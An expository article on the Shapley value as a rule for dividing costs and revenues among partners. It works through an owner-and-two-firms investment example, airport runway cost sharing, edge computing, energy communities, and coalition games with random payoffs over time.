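# The Shapley value as a rule for sharing costs and revenues when coalition payoffs are random over time

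## What the Shapley value is, and the investment used as an example

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. Each member receives the amount by which the group's payoff rises when that member joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in the early 1950s. Economists have since used it to split the cost of shared facilities, political scientists to measure the power of parties in a parliament, and statisticians to work out how much each variable contributes to a prediction.

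Partners in an investment can use such a rule when they pay for one asset together and earn more from it jointly than they could apart. They want to agree on each partner's share before the money comes in, when nobody knows how much there will be. Shapley's rule requires a definite payoff for every possible group of partners, but in an uncertain investment each group's payoff could take a range of values. The simplest solution is to use each group's average payoff.

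### Players, coalitions and coalition values

The Shapley value belongs to cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve but leaves out the individual moves and offers by which they achieve it. Serrano (2007) explains in *Cooperative Games* that the theory mostly takes as given that a group has formed and that certain payoffs are within its reach. The remaining problem is to find each member's payoff.

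The set of all players is N. Any group of players is a coalition, and N itself is the grand coalition. Each coalition S has a coalition value v(S), which is the net payoff (revenue minus cost) that S can obtain on its own. The empty coalition has value 0. The values of the nonempty coalitions fully describe the game. There are seven of these values with three players and 1,023 with ten.

One number per coalition is enough only if payoffs are transferable, meaning that players can pass money to one another and each unit one player gives up is a unit another gains. The number must also hold whatever players outside the coalition do. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) warned that v(S) is too pessimistic when outsiders could hurt S only by seriously harming themselves, because they would probably not carry out the threat. The assumption would also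 be doubtful for two rival ports on the same coast, because each port's earnings depend on whether the other exists.

Given all the coalition values, and supposing that everybody does join, the players have v(N) to divide. The question is how.

### An owner, two firms and an asset costing 60

Suppose an owner O has a site, and two firms, A and B, could each make money from an asset on it. The asset costs 60 to build and then runs for two periods. In each period A earns either 60 or 20, with equal chance, and A's result in the first period has no bearing on the second. B earns 30 in each period for certain. Without O nobody earns anything. A coalition that builds commits itself for both periods and bears the loss if there is one. (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy. Money in the second period counts the same as money in the first.)

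A's average revenue is 40 per period, so 80 over the life of the asset. B's is 60. Writing OA for the coalition of O and A, and so on, the coalition values are:

- v(OA) = 80 − 60 = 20
- v(OB) = 60 − 60 = 0
- v(OAB) = 80 + 60 − 60 = 80

Every other coalition is worth 0. O alone does not build, because it would pay 60 for an asset that earns nothing. A and B have no site, either alone or together. These values define the expected game, an ordinary game in which each coalition is worth the mean of its random payoff.

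Working together produces a gain because the partners pay 60 for the building only once, however many firms use it. B's 60 is therefore all profit when B joins O and A, but only just covers the building when B joins O alone.

That makes it hard to say what B's presence is worth. Paying each player what they add to the other two would take 220, but there is only 80 to share. B adds 60, and A and O add 80 each, because the remaining two players only break even if either A or O is missing. The players could instead sign up one at a time, with each paid what they add on signing. These payments always total 80, but B gets 60 by signing last and nothing by signing first, so everybody would want to sign last.

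### The average over joining orders

Shapley's solution keeps the second idea and averages out the luck of the order. The amount a player adds on joining is the player's marginal contribution, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where S is the coalition already there and i the newcomer. Hart, in *Classical Cooperative Theory II*, pictures the players entering a room one by one in random order, with each player's share equal to the average contribution on entering. Three players can enter in six orders:

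| Joining order | O adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, A, B | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| O, B, A | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| A, O, B | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| A, B, O | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| B, O, A | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| B, A, O | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 20 |

In the third row, for example, A comes first and adds nothing, O then raises the value to 20, and B raises it to 80. Each row adds up to 80, so the averages do too. The averages are the expected shares, which are 30 for O, 30 for A and 20 for B. These shares are net of the building cost, and how the partners would divide the cost and the revenue separately is a further question.

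In general, for n players,

$$\varphi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(P_i^R\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^R)\right]$$

where φᵢ(v) is the share of player i, R runs over all n! joining orders, and P is the set of players who come before i in the order R.

Many orders put the same players ahead of i, in a different sequence, and i's contribution is the same in all of them. Collecting those orders gives the second form of the formula, a weighted sum over coalitions:

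$$\varphi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

The weight is the probability that exactly the members of S join before i in a random joining order. The members of S can join in |S|! orders, and the players after i can join in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for joining first, 1/6 for joining after one particular player only, and 1/3 for joining last. B adds value only by joining OA, where it adds 60, so B's share is 1/3 × 60 = 20. The second form also takes much less work in larger games. With twenty players, there are about 2.4 billion billion joining orders, but a given player can join only 524,288 coalitions.

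O gets less than half, even though there is no business without O. Shapley's 1967 paper has a similar case, in which a landlord owns a cornfield and a number of peasants own no land. If the crop from k workers is worth f(k), a landlord who enters the room in position k adds f(k − 1), so the landlord's share is the average of f(0), f(1) and so on up to the full crop. That average is half the full crop if every worker adds the same amount. It is less if the field yields little until many people work it, because labour is then the scarce input. The investment resembles the second case because most of what the first firm to use the asset earns goes to cover the cost of building it, which lowers O's average.

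### Why this average: the axioms

Averaging over orders is neat, but so are other procedures, and the room is only a picture. Shapley's own argument ran differently. Shapley (1953), in *A value for n-person games*, wanted to know what the prospect of playing a game is worth to a player, and derived the answer from a short list of axioms, properties that any reasonable answer should have. Textbooks now usually give four:

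- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N). Otherwise the players leave money undivided or promise more than they have.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share, since only their names tell them apart.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing, having no claim on what the others earn.
- Additivity: a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of the player's shares in each, so it makes no difference whether the partners settle two projects together or one at a time.

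Exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms, and it pays each player the average of their marginal contributions over all joining orders. Serrano finds this surprising, since only the null player axiom has any apparent connection to marginal contributions. Shapley had three axioms because the original efficiency axiom also covered null players, and Sobolev gives that version in *Shapley value*.

The proof is short, and the investment can illustrate it. Hart starts with simple games in which a coalition earns a fixed sum if it contains every member of some group T, and nothing otherwise. The axioms determine how that sum is divided. Players outside T are null players and get nothing, while the members of T are interchangeable and split the sum equally. Every game is a combination of such simple games, some possibly with negative sums, so additivity determines the shares in every game. The expected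 game of the investment combines two simple games. One pays 20 to any coalition that contains O and A, and the other pays a further 60 to any coalition that contains O, A and B. Splitting the 20 two ways and the 60 three ways gives O and A 10 + 20 each and B 20, as before.

O and A get equal shares, even though O looks like the more important partner. A coalition missing either one makes no profit on average, so the symmetry axiom requires their shares to be the same.

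Airiau points out in *Cooperative Games Lecture 7* that if any one of the axioms is dropped, rules other than the Shapley value also satisfy the rest. For instance, an equal split of v(N) satisfies every axiom except the null player axiom, and would give each partner 26.67 regardless of what that partner contributed.

Additivity is the axiom people argue about. Serrano gives it less normative weight than the others and regards it as a mathematical convenience. Airiau finds it natural when the cost of a joint service is the sum of the costs of separate services, or when payoffs are expected payoffs, but notes that two games played together may lead people to behave in ways that neither would alone. For example, a firm with stakes in two projects might use one as leverage in the other, but additivity prevents this from affecting the shares. Hart mentions a variant that uses averages instead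 of sums. If two games are equally likely, each player's share in the average game must equal the average of that player's shares in the two. This variant is more relevant to an investment with uncertain revenue, because the expected game is such an average.

### Monotonicity and other routes to the same rule

The Shapley value can be justified without assuming additivity. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982; journal version 1985) replaces both additivity and the null player axiom with a single condition, strong monotonicity. This condition requires that player i's share not fall when the game changes so that i's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies it.

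The condition also implies that a player's share depends only on that player's own contributions, because the share can neither fall nor rise if those contributions do not change. Suppose B's revenue rises from 30 to 35 per period, so that v(OB) becomes 10 and v(OAB) becomes 90. A still adds 20 to O and 80 to OB, so A's share stays at 30. The extra 10 is split equally between B, whose share rises to 25, and O, without whom B could not have earned it.

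For a business partnership, this is probably a better argument than Shapley's own, because a partner can never lose by becoming more productive or cheaper to serve. Some other respected rules lack this guarantee. Young cites Nimrod Megiddo's example in which the nucleolus, a rule that minimizes the dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied coalition, cuts someone's share when the only change is that the grand coalition has more to divide.

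Hart reports Roger Myerson's result that, under the Shapley value, i always loses as much if j drops out as j loses if i drops out, and that no other efficient rule has this property in every game. If B leaves the investment, O and A have 20 to share, and O's share falls from 30 to 10. If O leaves, there is no investment, and B's share falls from 20 to 0. Each would lose 20 if the other left, so neither has the stronger threat. This gives them some reason to accept the division even if they have no interest in axioms.

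The Shapley value can also result from bargaining. Serrano describes a procedure, devised by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, in which a randomly chosen player proposes a division of v(N). If all the others accept, the bargaining ends. If anyone refuses, there is some risk that the proposer has to leave with nothing, and the others then continue without the proposer's contribution. If the players' strategies do not depend on earlier rounds, the only self-enforcing outcome gives each player the Shapley value on average. As the risk of expulsion approaches zero, it no longer matters who makes the proposal.

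### The core

A division can satisfy every axiom and still give some coalition less than it could earn on its own, so the partners may not stay together. The core is the set of divisions x that avoid this problem. The shares in x add up to v(N), and the members of every coalition S together receive at least v(S). Francis Edgeworth had the idea in 1881, and Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in the 1950s. Serrano treats the core mainly as a prediction of where free bargaining between coalitions could settle, and the Shapley value mainly as a recommendation.

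The Shapley value need not lie in the core. One example is a glove market that Shapley used to study prices. A left-hand and a right-hand glove sell together for a dollar, and an odd glove is worthless. If one trader owns a left-hand glove and two others each own a right-hand one, the Shapley value gives the left-hand owner $0.667 and each right-hand owner $0.167. The left-hand owner and either of the others therefore get about $0.83 between them, but they could leave and sell their pair for a dollar. The only division in the core gives the whole dollar to the left-hand owner, because the right-hand owners can always undercut each other until they get nothing. It is debatable which division is fairer, since only the Shapley value gives the right-hand owners some credit for being needed.

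In other games no division is stable. In Serrano's example, any two of three players can secure a payoff of 1, and all three together also get 1. A stable division would have to give each pair at least 1. Since each player belongs to two pairs, the three payoffs would have to total at least 1.5, but only 1 is available, so the core is empty. The Shapley value gives each player 1/3, and any two players could do better by excluding the other.

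The Shapley value always lies in the core of a convex game, where a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, showed that the value of such a game is the centre of gravity of the core's corners. The value can also lie in the core when the game is not convex. Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, studied three-player games in which coalitions never lose by merging and the core is not empty. The Shapley value lies in the core in 64 per cent of these games, more than twice the share that are convex.

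The expected game of the investment is convex. B adds nothing to O and 60 to OA; A adds 20 to O and 80 to OB; O adds 20 to A, nothing to B, and 80 to AB. The core consists of every division of the 80 in which no share is negative and B gets at most 60, since O and A can expect to make 20 without B. Either O or A could receive all 80 without any coalition gaining on average by leaving. The core's four corners are the rows of the joining-order table, where two of them appear twice. The average of the six rows gives 30 to O, 30 to A and 20 to B, so O and A together receive 60, three times what they could expect to make as a pair.

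## Dividing a shared cost and a shared revenue by marginal contribution

The expected shares of 30, 30 and 20 are net amounts, so they do not show who pays the builder or how much of its revenue each firm must hand over. To find that out, the partners can apply the same rule to the cost and the revenue separately. Cost is easier to start with, because in one classic case the Shapley value takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

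### A runway for three airlines

Suppose three airlines share an airport. The first flies small planes and needs a runway that costs 6, the second needs one that costs 12, and the third needs one that costs 21. A runway long enough for the largest planes serves the others at no extra cost, so the airport builds that one and must recover its cost of 21. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, studied games of this kind, in which serving a group costs as much as serving its most expensive member. They found that a simple rule, already proposed by others for landing charges, gives the Shapley value.

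The rule divides the cost of each section of the runway equally among the airlines that need it. All three airlines need the first section, which costs 6, so each pays 2. The second and third airlines need the next section, which also costs 6, so each pays 3. Only the third airline needs the last section, so it pays the full 9. The total charges are 2, 5 and 14.

The equal split among a section's users follows from letting the airlines arrive in random order, with each paying for whatever runway it needs that is not there yet. The first user of a section to arrive pays for all of it, and later users pay nothing for it. Each of a section's k users is equally likely to arrive first, so each pays 1/k of the cost on average. An airline that does not need the section never pays for it. The axioms lead to the same charges. Each section is its own cost game, in which the airlines that do not need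 it are null players and those that do are interchangeable, and additivity lets us sum the charges across sections.

Thomson (2014) remarks in *Cost allocation and airport problems* that people new to the problem often come up with this rule themselves. The rule is also standard for irrigation ditches, where the rancher at the far end needs the whole ditch and the one nearest the headgate needs only the first stretch.

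Other rules are also reasonable. Charging each airline in proportion to the cost of the runway it needs gives 3.23, 6.46 and 11.31, and the nucleolus gives 3, 4.50 and 13.50. Under both of these rules and the Shapley value, no group of airlines pays more than a runway of its own would cost, so that test does not single out the Shapley value. A better argument for the Shapley value is that the first two airlines' charges stay at 2 and 5 when the third buys bigger planes and needs a runway that costs 30. Proportional charges for the first two would rise to 3.75 and 7.50, although neither will ever use the extra length.

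*Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) shows that every coalitional game can take the same form as the runway example if some of the facilities bring in a subsidy instead of costing money. The Shapley value then splits each cost and each subsidy equally among the facility's users.

### The cost and revenue of the investment

In the investment of O, A and B, the subsidies are the firms' revenues. A's average revenue of 80 requires both O and A, so they split it equally. O and B split B's 60 equally for the same reason. The revenue shares are therefore 70 for O, 40 for A and 30 for B.

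The cost of 60 arises as soon as a coalition contains O and at least one firm. When the players enter a room one at a time, the player who completes the first such coalition pays the 60. A pays only if O enters first and A second, which happens in one of the six orders, so A's share of the cost is 10. By the same reasoning, B's share is also 10. O pays in the other four orders, so O's share is 40.

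| | O | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | 70 | 40 | 30 | 140 |
| Share of cost | 40 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Net share | 30 | 30 | 20 | 80 |

By additivity, the last row matches the expected shares of the original game. O bears two thirds of the cost even though it has no customers, but it also receives half of all the revenue, so its cost and revenue shares make sense only together.

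Unlike the third row, the first two depend on whether O and B would build as a pair. They would only break even, so they could just as well not build, and the pair would then have neither revenue nor cost. In that case the revenue shares become 60, 60 and 20 and the cost shares 30, 30 and 0, but the net shares are still 30, 30 and 20. Partners who want to quote separate percentages for cost and revenue therefore have to agree on what each coalition would have built, and use the same answer in both calculations. A tie like this one doesn't matter if they quote only net shares.

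### From shares to payments

Reaching these shares requires transfers, because on average A collects 80 from its customers, B collects 60 and O collects nothing. A keeps 30 and passes on 50, while B keeps 20 and passes on 40. The 90 they pass on covers the building cost of 60 and leaves 30 for O.

A player's payment is the revenue it collects minus its share, and a negative payment is money received. A pays 50, of which 10 is its share of the cost and 40 is revenue that belongs to O. B pays 40, of which 10 is for the building and 30 is for O. O is due 70 from the firms but owes 40 towards the building, so it receives 30.

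All this depends on counting O as a player. If A and B could use the site without O's permission, they would split the cost at 30 each, like two airlines that need the same runway, leaving A with 50, B with 30 and O with nothing. The asset, the customers and the cost would be the same. The only difference would be that O could not keep the firms off the site, which is a matter of property law rather than game theory.

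### Joint investment in edge computing

*Coalitional Game-Theoretical Approach to Coinvestment with Application to Edge Computing* (Patanè, Kiedanski and colleagues, 2022) models an investment with much the same kinds of players. Edge computing means placing computers close to their users, for example at mobile phone masts, so that services such as augmented reality respond faster. One player, the network owner, controls the sites. The others are service providers, who can earn more from their users if they have processors there. Patanè and colleagues argue that the equipment costs too much for the owner to buy alone.

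A coalition that includes the owner decides how much processing capacity to buy and how to divide it, so as to earn as much as possible:

$$v(S)=\max_{h\ge 0}\left[D\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{t=1}^{96}u_i(l_{i,t},h_i)-d\sum_{i\in S}h_i\right]$$

The sums run over the providers in S. Provider i receives capacity hᵢ, its users send l requests in quarter-hour t of the day, and uᵢ is the revenue from serving them. D is the number of days the investment lasts, and d is the price of a unit of capacity. Extra capacity raises revenue, but by less and less. A coalition without the owner has no sites, so its value is 0.

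The proof that this game is convex uses the fact that a provider's capacity affects only that provider's own revenue and cost, so the coalition can solve the problem separately for each provider. Let wᵢ be the largest net profit that provider i can make at the owner's sites. It cannot be negative, because the provider can always take no capacity. The value of a coalition that includes the owner is the sum of its providers' wᵢ. A provider adds wᵢ to any coalition that includes the owner and nothing to one that doesn't. The owner adds the sum of wᵢ over the providers already in the coalition, which never falls as more providers join. Marginal contributions therefore never shrink as the coalition grows, so the game is convex.

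Convexity in turn guarantees that the Shapley value is in the core. Suppose the players join in some order and each receives what they add on joining. When a member of any coalition S joins, the earlier members of S are already there, perhaps with some outsiders. In a convex game, the outsiders never reduce what the new player adds. Each member of S therefore receives at least what they would have added if only the members of S had joined, in the same order, and those amounts total v(S). Since S receives at least v(S) in every joining order, it also receives at least v(S) on average.

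Patanè and colleagues also prove that the owner always gets half of the total. Each wᵢ depends only on the owner and provider i, so the two split it equally. With firms A and B, O gets only 30 out of 80 because A and B share a single asset, so whichever firm joins second adds its revenue at no further cost. The providers each need their own processors and save nothing by investing together. The model therefore includes the gain from access to the owner's sites but not the saving from a shared facility, which is often the main reason to invest jointly.

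In the first simulation, two providers earn the same amount per request, but provider 1 has four times as much traffic as provider 2. As total traffic grows, the coalition's value rises roughly in proportion, while the capacity it buys rises more slowly. Provider 1 gets more capacity than provider 2, but far less than four times as much, because of diminishing returns. In the second simulation, the value of requests to provider 2 keeps rising while the value of requests to provider 1 falls. Capacity moves to provider 2 until provider 1 has none, and the owner's share stays at half throughout.

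The payments that Patanè and colleagues report look like a mistake. They calculate them as in the example above, by subtracting each player's share from that player's revenue, and report that only provider 2, the small one, pays anything, while the owner and provider 1 both receive money. But a provider that collects r from its users and needs processors costing c has a share of (r − c)/2, so it must pay r − (r − c)/2 = (r + c)/2, which is always positive. Both providers should therefore pay, and the large one should pay more. At one point Patanè and colleagues also set provider 1's revenue at a quarter of provider 2's, which reverses the two providers, and a swap like this could have produced the reported payments. It would not affect the convexity proof or the equal split with the owner.

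The model assumes that future traffic is known. Sakr, Araldo and colleagues (2025) later dropped this assumption in *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory*.

### Ten households in Amsterdam

Many sharing problems are not convex, and in these the Shapley value may lie outside the core. *A Cooperative Game-Theoretic Framework for Real-Time Deviation Settlement in Local Energy Communities* (González-Rueda, Núñez Lugilde and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with data from ten Amsterdam households over one day. The households trade electricity among themselves in amounts they commit to a day ahead. On the day, some have more than planned and others less. A household on its own would sell its surplus to the grid at a low price or buy what it lacks at a high one. A group can first use some members' surpluses to cover others' shortfalls, and its coalition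 value is what it then earns or pays for the remainder.

In the hour that González-Rueda and colleagues examine most closely, the grid charged 10.95 per unit and paid 4.45, so every unit exchanged within the community saved 6.50. Four households were short by 3.2 units in total, and five had a combined surplus of 4.6 units. The total gain from cooperation was therefore about 20.8. The Shapley value gives about 60 per cent of this gain to the households that were short and nearly all the rest to those with a surplus.

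However, the two largest surpluses totaled 3.9 units, enough to cover the whole shortfall. The two households with these surpluses and the four that were short could have made the entire gain of 20.8 by themselves, but the Shapley value gives them only 19.5. As in the glove market, the scarce side could make the others compete to trade with it. The nucleolus, which always lies in the core of this game, gives almost all of the gain to the four households that were short.

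The Shapley value was outside the core in every hour in which some households had a surplus and others a shortfall. In those hours, about 80 per cent of coalitions still received at least what they could have obtained on their own, compared with 68 per cent under a proportional rule. The Shapley value also spread the gains more widely than the nucleolus. A household gained something from cooperating in a given hour in 99.6 per cent of cases, compared with only 30 per cent under the nucleolus.

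It is debatable how much the instability matters. The households cannot leave during the day, the group that would profit from leaving may change from hour to hour, and a household thinking of quitting will probably look at its bill over several months. For such longer periods the Shapley value has a practical advantage, because additivity makes the hourly shares sum to the daily ones. One household receives 235.32 for the day whether the community settles each hour separately or the whole day at once. Under the nucleolus, it would receive 236.51 with hourly settlement and 240.52 with daily settlement, so members could also quarrel over the accounting period.

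### Outside options

A common objection to the Shapley value is that it leaves out what partners could earn elsewhere. Suppose B has an offer from another site worth a net 25. B will then leave, because its share of 20 is too low.

The objection is to the coalition values, which should have included the offer. With the offer included, B alone, OB and AB are each worth 25, and the other values stay the same. The Shapley value then gives B its 25, splits 20 equally between O and A, and divides the remaining 35 equally among all three. B gets 36.67, and O and A get 21.67 each. B's share rises by almost 17 because of an offer that B never takes up. O and A may well find that excessive and argue that 25 is enough to keep B. They would also want proof that the offer exists.

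Some models include what each participant could do alone. *From Individual to Shared Ownership* (Yu, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) considers three data centre operators who could buy solar plants separately or share one, and defines each coalition's value as what it saves compared with buying all its electricity from the grid. With a government subsidy, three separate plants would save $30.102 million over twenty years, and a joint plant $30.113 million. Cooperation adds only about $11,000, so what each operator could save alone determines almost the entire division, and the choice of sharing rule hardly matters.

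Leaving is sometimes impossible, for example when an airline has no other runway within reach. Thomson still regards the cost of a separate facility as a useful benchmark, because a group that pays more than that is subsidising the others.

### Who counts as one player

The shares also depend on how the participants are divided into players. Suppose O's site consists of two plots, both of which the asset needs, and O transfers one of them to a sister company. The business is unchanged, but it now has four players. All four equally split the 60 that requires all of them, and the two owners and A equally split the 20 that requires only those three. The owners together now receive 43.33 instead of 30, at the expense of A and B.

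The airport has the same difficulty, because a player could be an airline or a single landing. If the second airline lands twice and each landing counts as a player, the first section has four users and the second section has three. The second airline's bill rises from 5 to 7, while the first pays 1.50 and the third 12.50. That may be reasonable, since an airline that lands more often uses the runway more, but somebody has to decide what counts as a player before applying the formula.

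One remedy is to give the players weights and divide each cost or gain in proportion to them. If O and the sister company each have half the weight of a firm, together they receive 30 again. In a three-player example in *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (2026), doubling the second player's weight changes the ordinary shares of 30, 45 and 15 to 20, 60 and 10. The effect is large, so the partners may argue about the weights instead.

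Another remedy is Guillermo Owen's version of the Shapley value, in which players belong to groups and the members of a group always join one directly after another. *Owen's Coalitional Value and Aircraft Landing Fees* (Vasquez-Brage, van den Nouweland and Garcia-Jurado, 1997) applies it to airports. If each airline's landings form a group, the second airline's bill goes back to 5 however often it lands. In a business partnership, it is probably simplest for the contract to list the players and treat anything a partner later splits off as still belonging to that partner.

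### The number of coalitions

Every additional player doubles the number of coalitions, and finding the value of each one may take substantial calculation. According to Cremers (2022), exact calculation is feasible only for energy communities of up to a few dozen members. *Fair Sharing* (2019) proves that for one way of sharing taxi rides, no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

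These limits apply to games without a structure that simplifies the calculation. The runway charges need only one division per section, even with thousands of landings. In the model of Patanè and colleagues, one optimisation per provider is enough, because every provider receives half of its own wᵢ. Yu and colleagues avoid listing the coalitions by giving up the Shapley value and obtaining a division in the core from a single optimisation for the grand coalition.

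The Shapley value can also be approximated, either by sampling joining orders at random or by treating similar players as identical. Park, Kwag and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Cost Allocation in Energy Communities*, tried the second method on six communities in a simulated electricity network. The communities formed three pairs of close neighbours with identical equipment, so it made almost no difference which member of a pair was in a coalition. Treating the members of each pair as identical cut the number of coalitions to calculate from 64 to 27 and the computing time from 719 to 304 seconds. The error was at most 0.54 per cent for the four communities that saved more than $30 each; the other two saved less than a cent. In a second network, where the members of a pair were less alike, the errors in the communities' final costs reached 3.3 per cent.

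For most joint investments, agreeing on the coalitions' values is much harder than computing the shares from them. A laptop can easily handle the 31 coalitions that five partners can form, but nearly all of the 31 values describe businesses that will never exist. Once the asset is running, O, A and B can check A's revenue in the accounts, but the accounts will not show what O and B would have earned without A.

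## Describing coalition payoffs that are random

The expected game assigns A a revenue of 40 per period, but A actually earns either 60 or 20. The three partners therefore have 120, 80 or 40 to divide in any one period. A fuller description has to specify every coalition's payoff in each of these outcomes.

### One game for each state

A state is one way all the uncertain revenues and costs could turn out over the whole investment. A can do well or badly in each of two periods, so the investment has four states, each with probability 1/4. Nothing is uncertain within a state, so the coalitions' payoffs form an ordinary game. A random game consists of one such game for each state, together with the state's probability.

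| A's revenue in periods 1 and 2 | Probability | OA | OB | OAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60 | 1/4 | 60 | 0 | 120 |
| 60, 20 | 1/4 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 20, 60 | 1/4 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 20, 20 | 1/4 | −20 | 0 | 40 |
| Mean | | 20 | 0 | 80 |

The other coalitions get 0 in every state. O and A must decide whether to build before they know A's revenue, so the pair builds in all four states and loses 20 in the last.

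The bottom row is the expected game. If π(ω) is the probability of state ω, and v with the subscript ω is the game in that state, then

$$v(S)=\sum_{\omega}\pi(\omega)\,v_\omega(S)$$

The survey *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) uses the same definition for parties who agree on the probabilities.

The average has to be taken over payoffs, because the payoff at average revenue or average demand can differ from the average payoff. *Dynamic Realization Games in Newsvendor Inventory Centralization* (Dror, Guardiola and colleagues, 2024) studies an inventory problem where this happens. Shops order newspapers before they know how many they will sell. They pay to dispose of each unsold copy and lose the profit on each copy they could have sold but did not have. Suppose a shop orders 10 copies and demand is either 5 or 15, with equal chance. At the average demand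 of 10 it would have neither cost, but in fact it always has 5 copies too many or 5 too few. In the investment, the two methods give the same answer because OA's payoff rises and falls one for one with A's revenue. They give different answers once O and A can react to what they learn.

### How coalitions' payoffs move together

A simpler description would list each coalition's possible payoffs separately. OA gets 60, 20 or −20, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and OAB gets 120, 80 or 40 with the same probabilities. These lists are enough to calculate the expected game, but they don't show which payoffs occur together. They therefore can't give the distribution of a marginal contribution, which is the difference between two coalitions' payoffs in the same state.

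In the table, B always adds 60 to OA's payoff, because A's good and bad periods affect OA and OAB equally. But the separate lists would also fit a case where OAB does best exactly when OA would have done worst. B would then add 140 in one state (120 instead of −20), 60 in two states, and −20 in the last (40 instead of 60), which still averages 60. B's share is a third of this contribution, so it would be 46.67, 20 or −6.67, depending on the state, instead of always 20.

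The variance of B's contribution shows the same thing:

$$\mathrm{Var}[v(OAB)-v(OA)]=\mathrm{Var}[v(OAB)]+\mathrm{Var}[v(OA)]-2\,\mathrm{Cov}[v(OAB),v(OA)]$$

Both variances on the right are 800. For the investment, the covariance is also 800, so the total is 0. The total would be 1,600 if the two payoffs were uncorrelated and 3,200 if they were perfectly negatively correlated. Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, proved that, in general, a player's mean share depends only on the coalitions' mean values, but the variance of that share depends on how the values of different coalitions vary together.

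Listing states avoids the problem, because each state fixes the payoffs of all coalitions at once. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), a paper on explaining statistical predictions, writes the random game as V(S, U), where S is a coalition and U stands for everything left to chance. Fixing U gives an ordinary game, so a single draw of U determines the payoff of every coalition.

### What a coalition knows when it decides

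The payoffs in the table also depend on when the coalitions make their decisions. A University of Texas guide to stochastic programming, the mathematics of planning under uncertainty, uses "no recourse" for decisions made before the random outcomes are known and "wait and see" for decisions made after everything is known. Many real decisions lie in between, because people decide some things early and adjust others as they learn more.

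The investment as described so far has no recourse, and neither does the edge computing model of Sakr and colleagues. In that model, each coalition maximises its expected payoff and divides capacity among its members by a timetable drawn up in advance, so a provider with an unexpectedly busy afternoon gets no extra capacity.

Now suppose that O and A could learn A's revenues for both periods before building. They would decline to build when these total 40, since the asset costs 60. Their loss of 20 in the last state becomes 0, and v(OA) rises from 20 to

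$$\tfrac14(60+20+20+0)=25$$

The other values stay the same. All three partners together would build in every state anyway, because B's revenue alone covers the cost. O and B still only break even. O and A now split 25 equally, and all three split the remaining 55 equally. The shares are about 30.8 for O, 30.8 for A and 18.3 for B.

The rule is the same as before, but it is applied to a different game. The three partners build the same asset, earn the same revenue and have the same 80 to share on average. However, B's share falls by 1.67, because O and A would do better without B if they knew A's revenues than if they didn't. If this seems unfair to B, the assumption to question is that O and A could have known those revenues, because that assumption changed the shares.

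Better information can never lower a coalition's own value, provided it costs nothing. Let w(q, ω) be what a coalition gets from plan q in state ω. With no recourse, the coalition picks the plan with the best average, and with full knowledge it picks the best plan for each state:

$$\max_q \mathbb{E}[w(q,\omega)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_q w(q,\omega)\right]$$

A student report from Lancaster University (2025) defines the expected value of perfect information as the wait-and-see value minus the value of the best decision made without that information. It is 5 for OA and 0 for OAB, so O and A would pay at most 5 for a market study that provided the information. A study costing 3 would leave v(OA) at 22.

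Some information adds nothing to a coalition's value. If O and A could learn only A's first-period revenue before deciding whether to build, v(OA) would stay at 20. If that revenue were 20, they would expect another 40 in the second period, and the total would just cover the cost, so they would gain nothing by declining to build.

Özen, Slikker and Norde (2007), in *A General Framework for Cooperation under Uncertainty*, cover the cases in between. A coalition first chooses a strategy q at a cost C(q), then sees the state, and then takes a further action m, chosen from those that q and the state still allow. Its value is

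$$v(S)=\max_{q}\left\{-C(q)+\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{m} Z_S(m,\omega)\right]\right\}$$

where Z is the coalition's revenue from the later action. One of their examples is a group of companies that need loans for two periods and do not yet know how much they will need in the second. A two-period loan costs no more than two one-period loans in a row, but a company may turn out not to need it for the second period. When the second period comes, the group can move spare money to the members who are short, and borrow only what is still missing. If the companies had to fix in advance who would get how much of the long loan, borrowing together would be no cheaper than borrowing separately on the same terms. The whole gain from cooperation comes from being able to adjust.

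The partners could adjust the investment in this way if they paid 35 before the first period and 25 before the second, and if A knew its second-period orders before the second payment was due. O and A would then stop after one period whenever A was about to earn only 20. This would save them 5 half the time, so v(OA) would be 22.5 and B's share would be 19.17. If they had full knowledge from the start, O and A could also decline to build in the worst state, and v(OA) would be 26.25.

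### Payoffs that nobody observes

The accounts show only what the grand coalition earned, so the partners need a model to estimate what every other coalition would have earned in the state that occurred.

Timmer, Borm and Tijs, in *Convexity in Stochastic Cooperative Situations*, describe a pianist and a violinist who each play at a different hotel for a small wage plus tips. A third hotel offers to hire them as a duo. If they accept, they will find out what a duo earns in tips, but neither will know what they would have earned alone in the same month.

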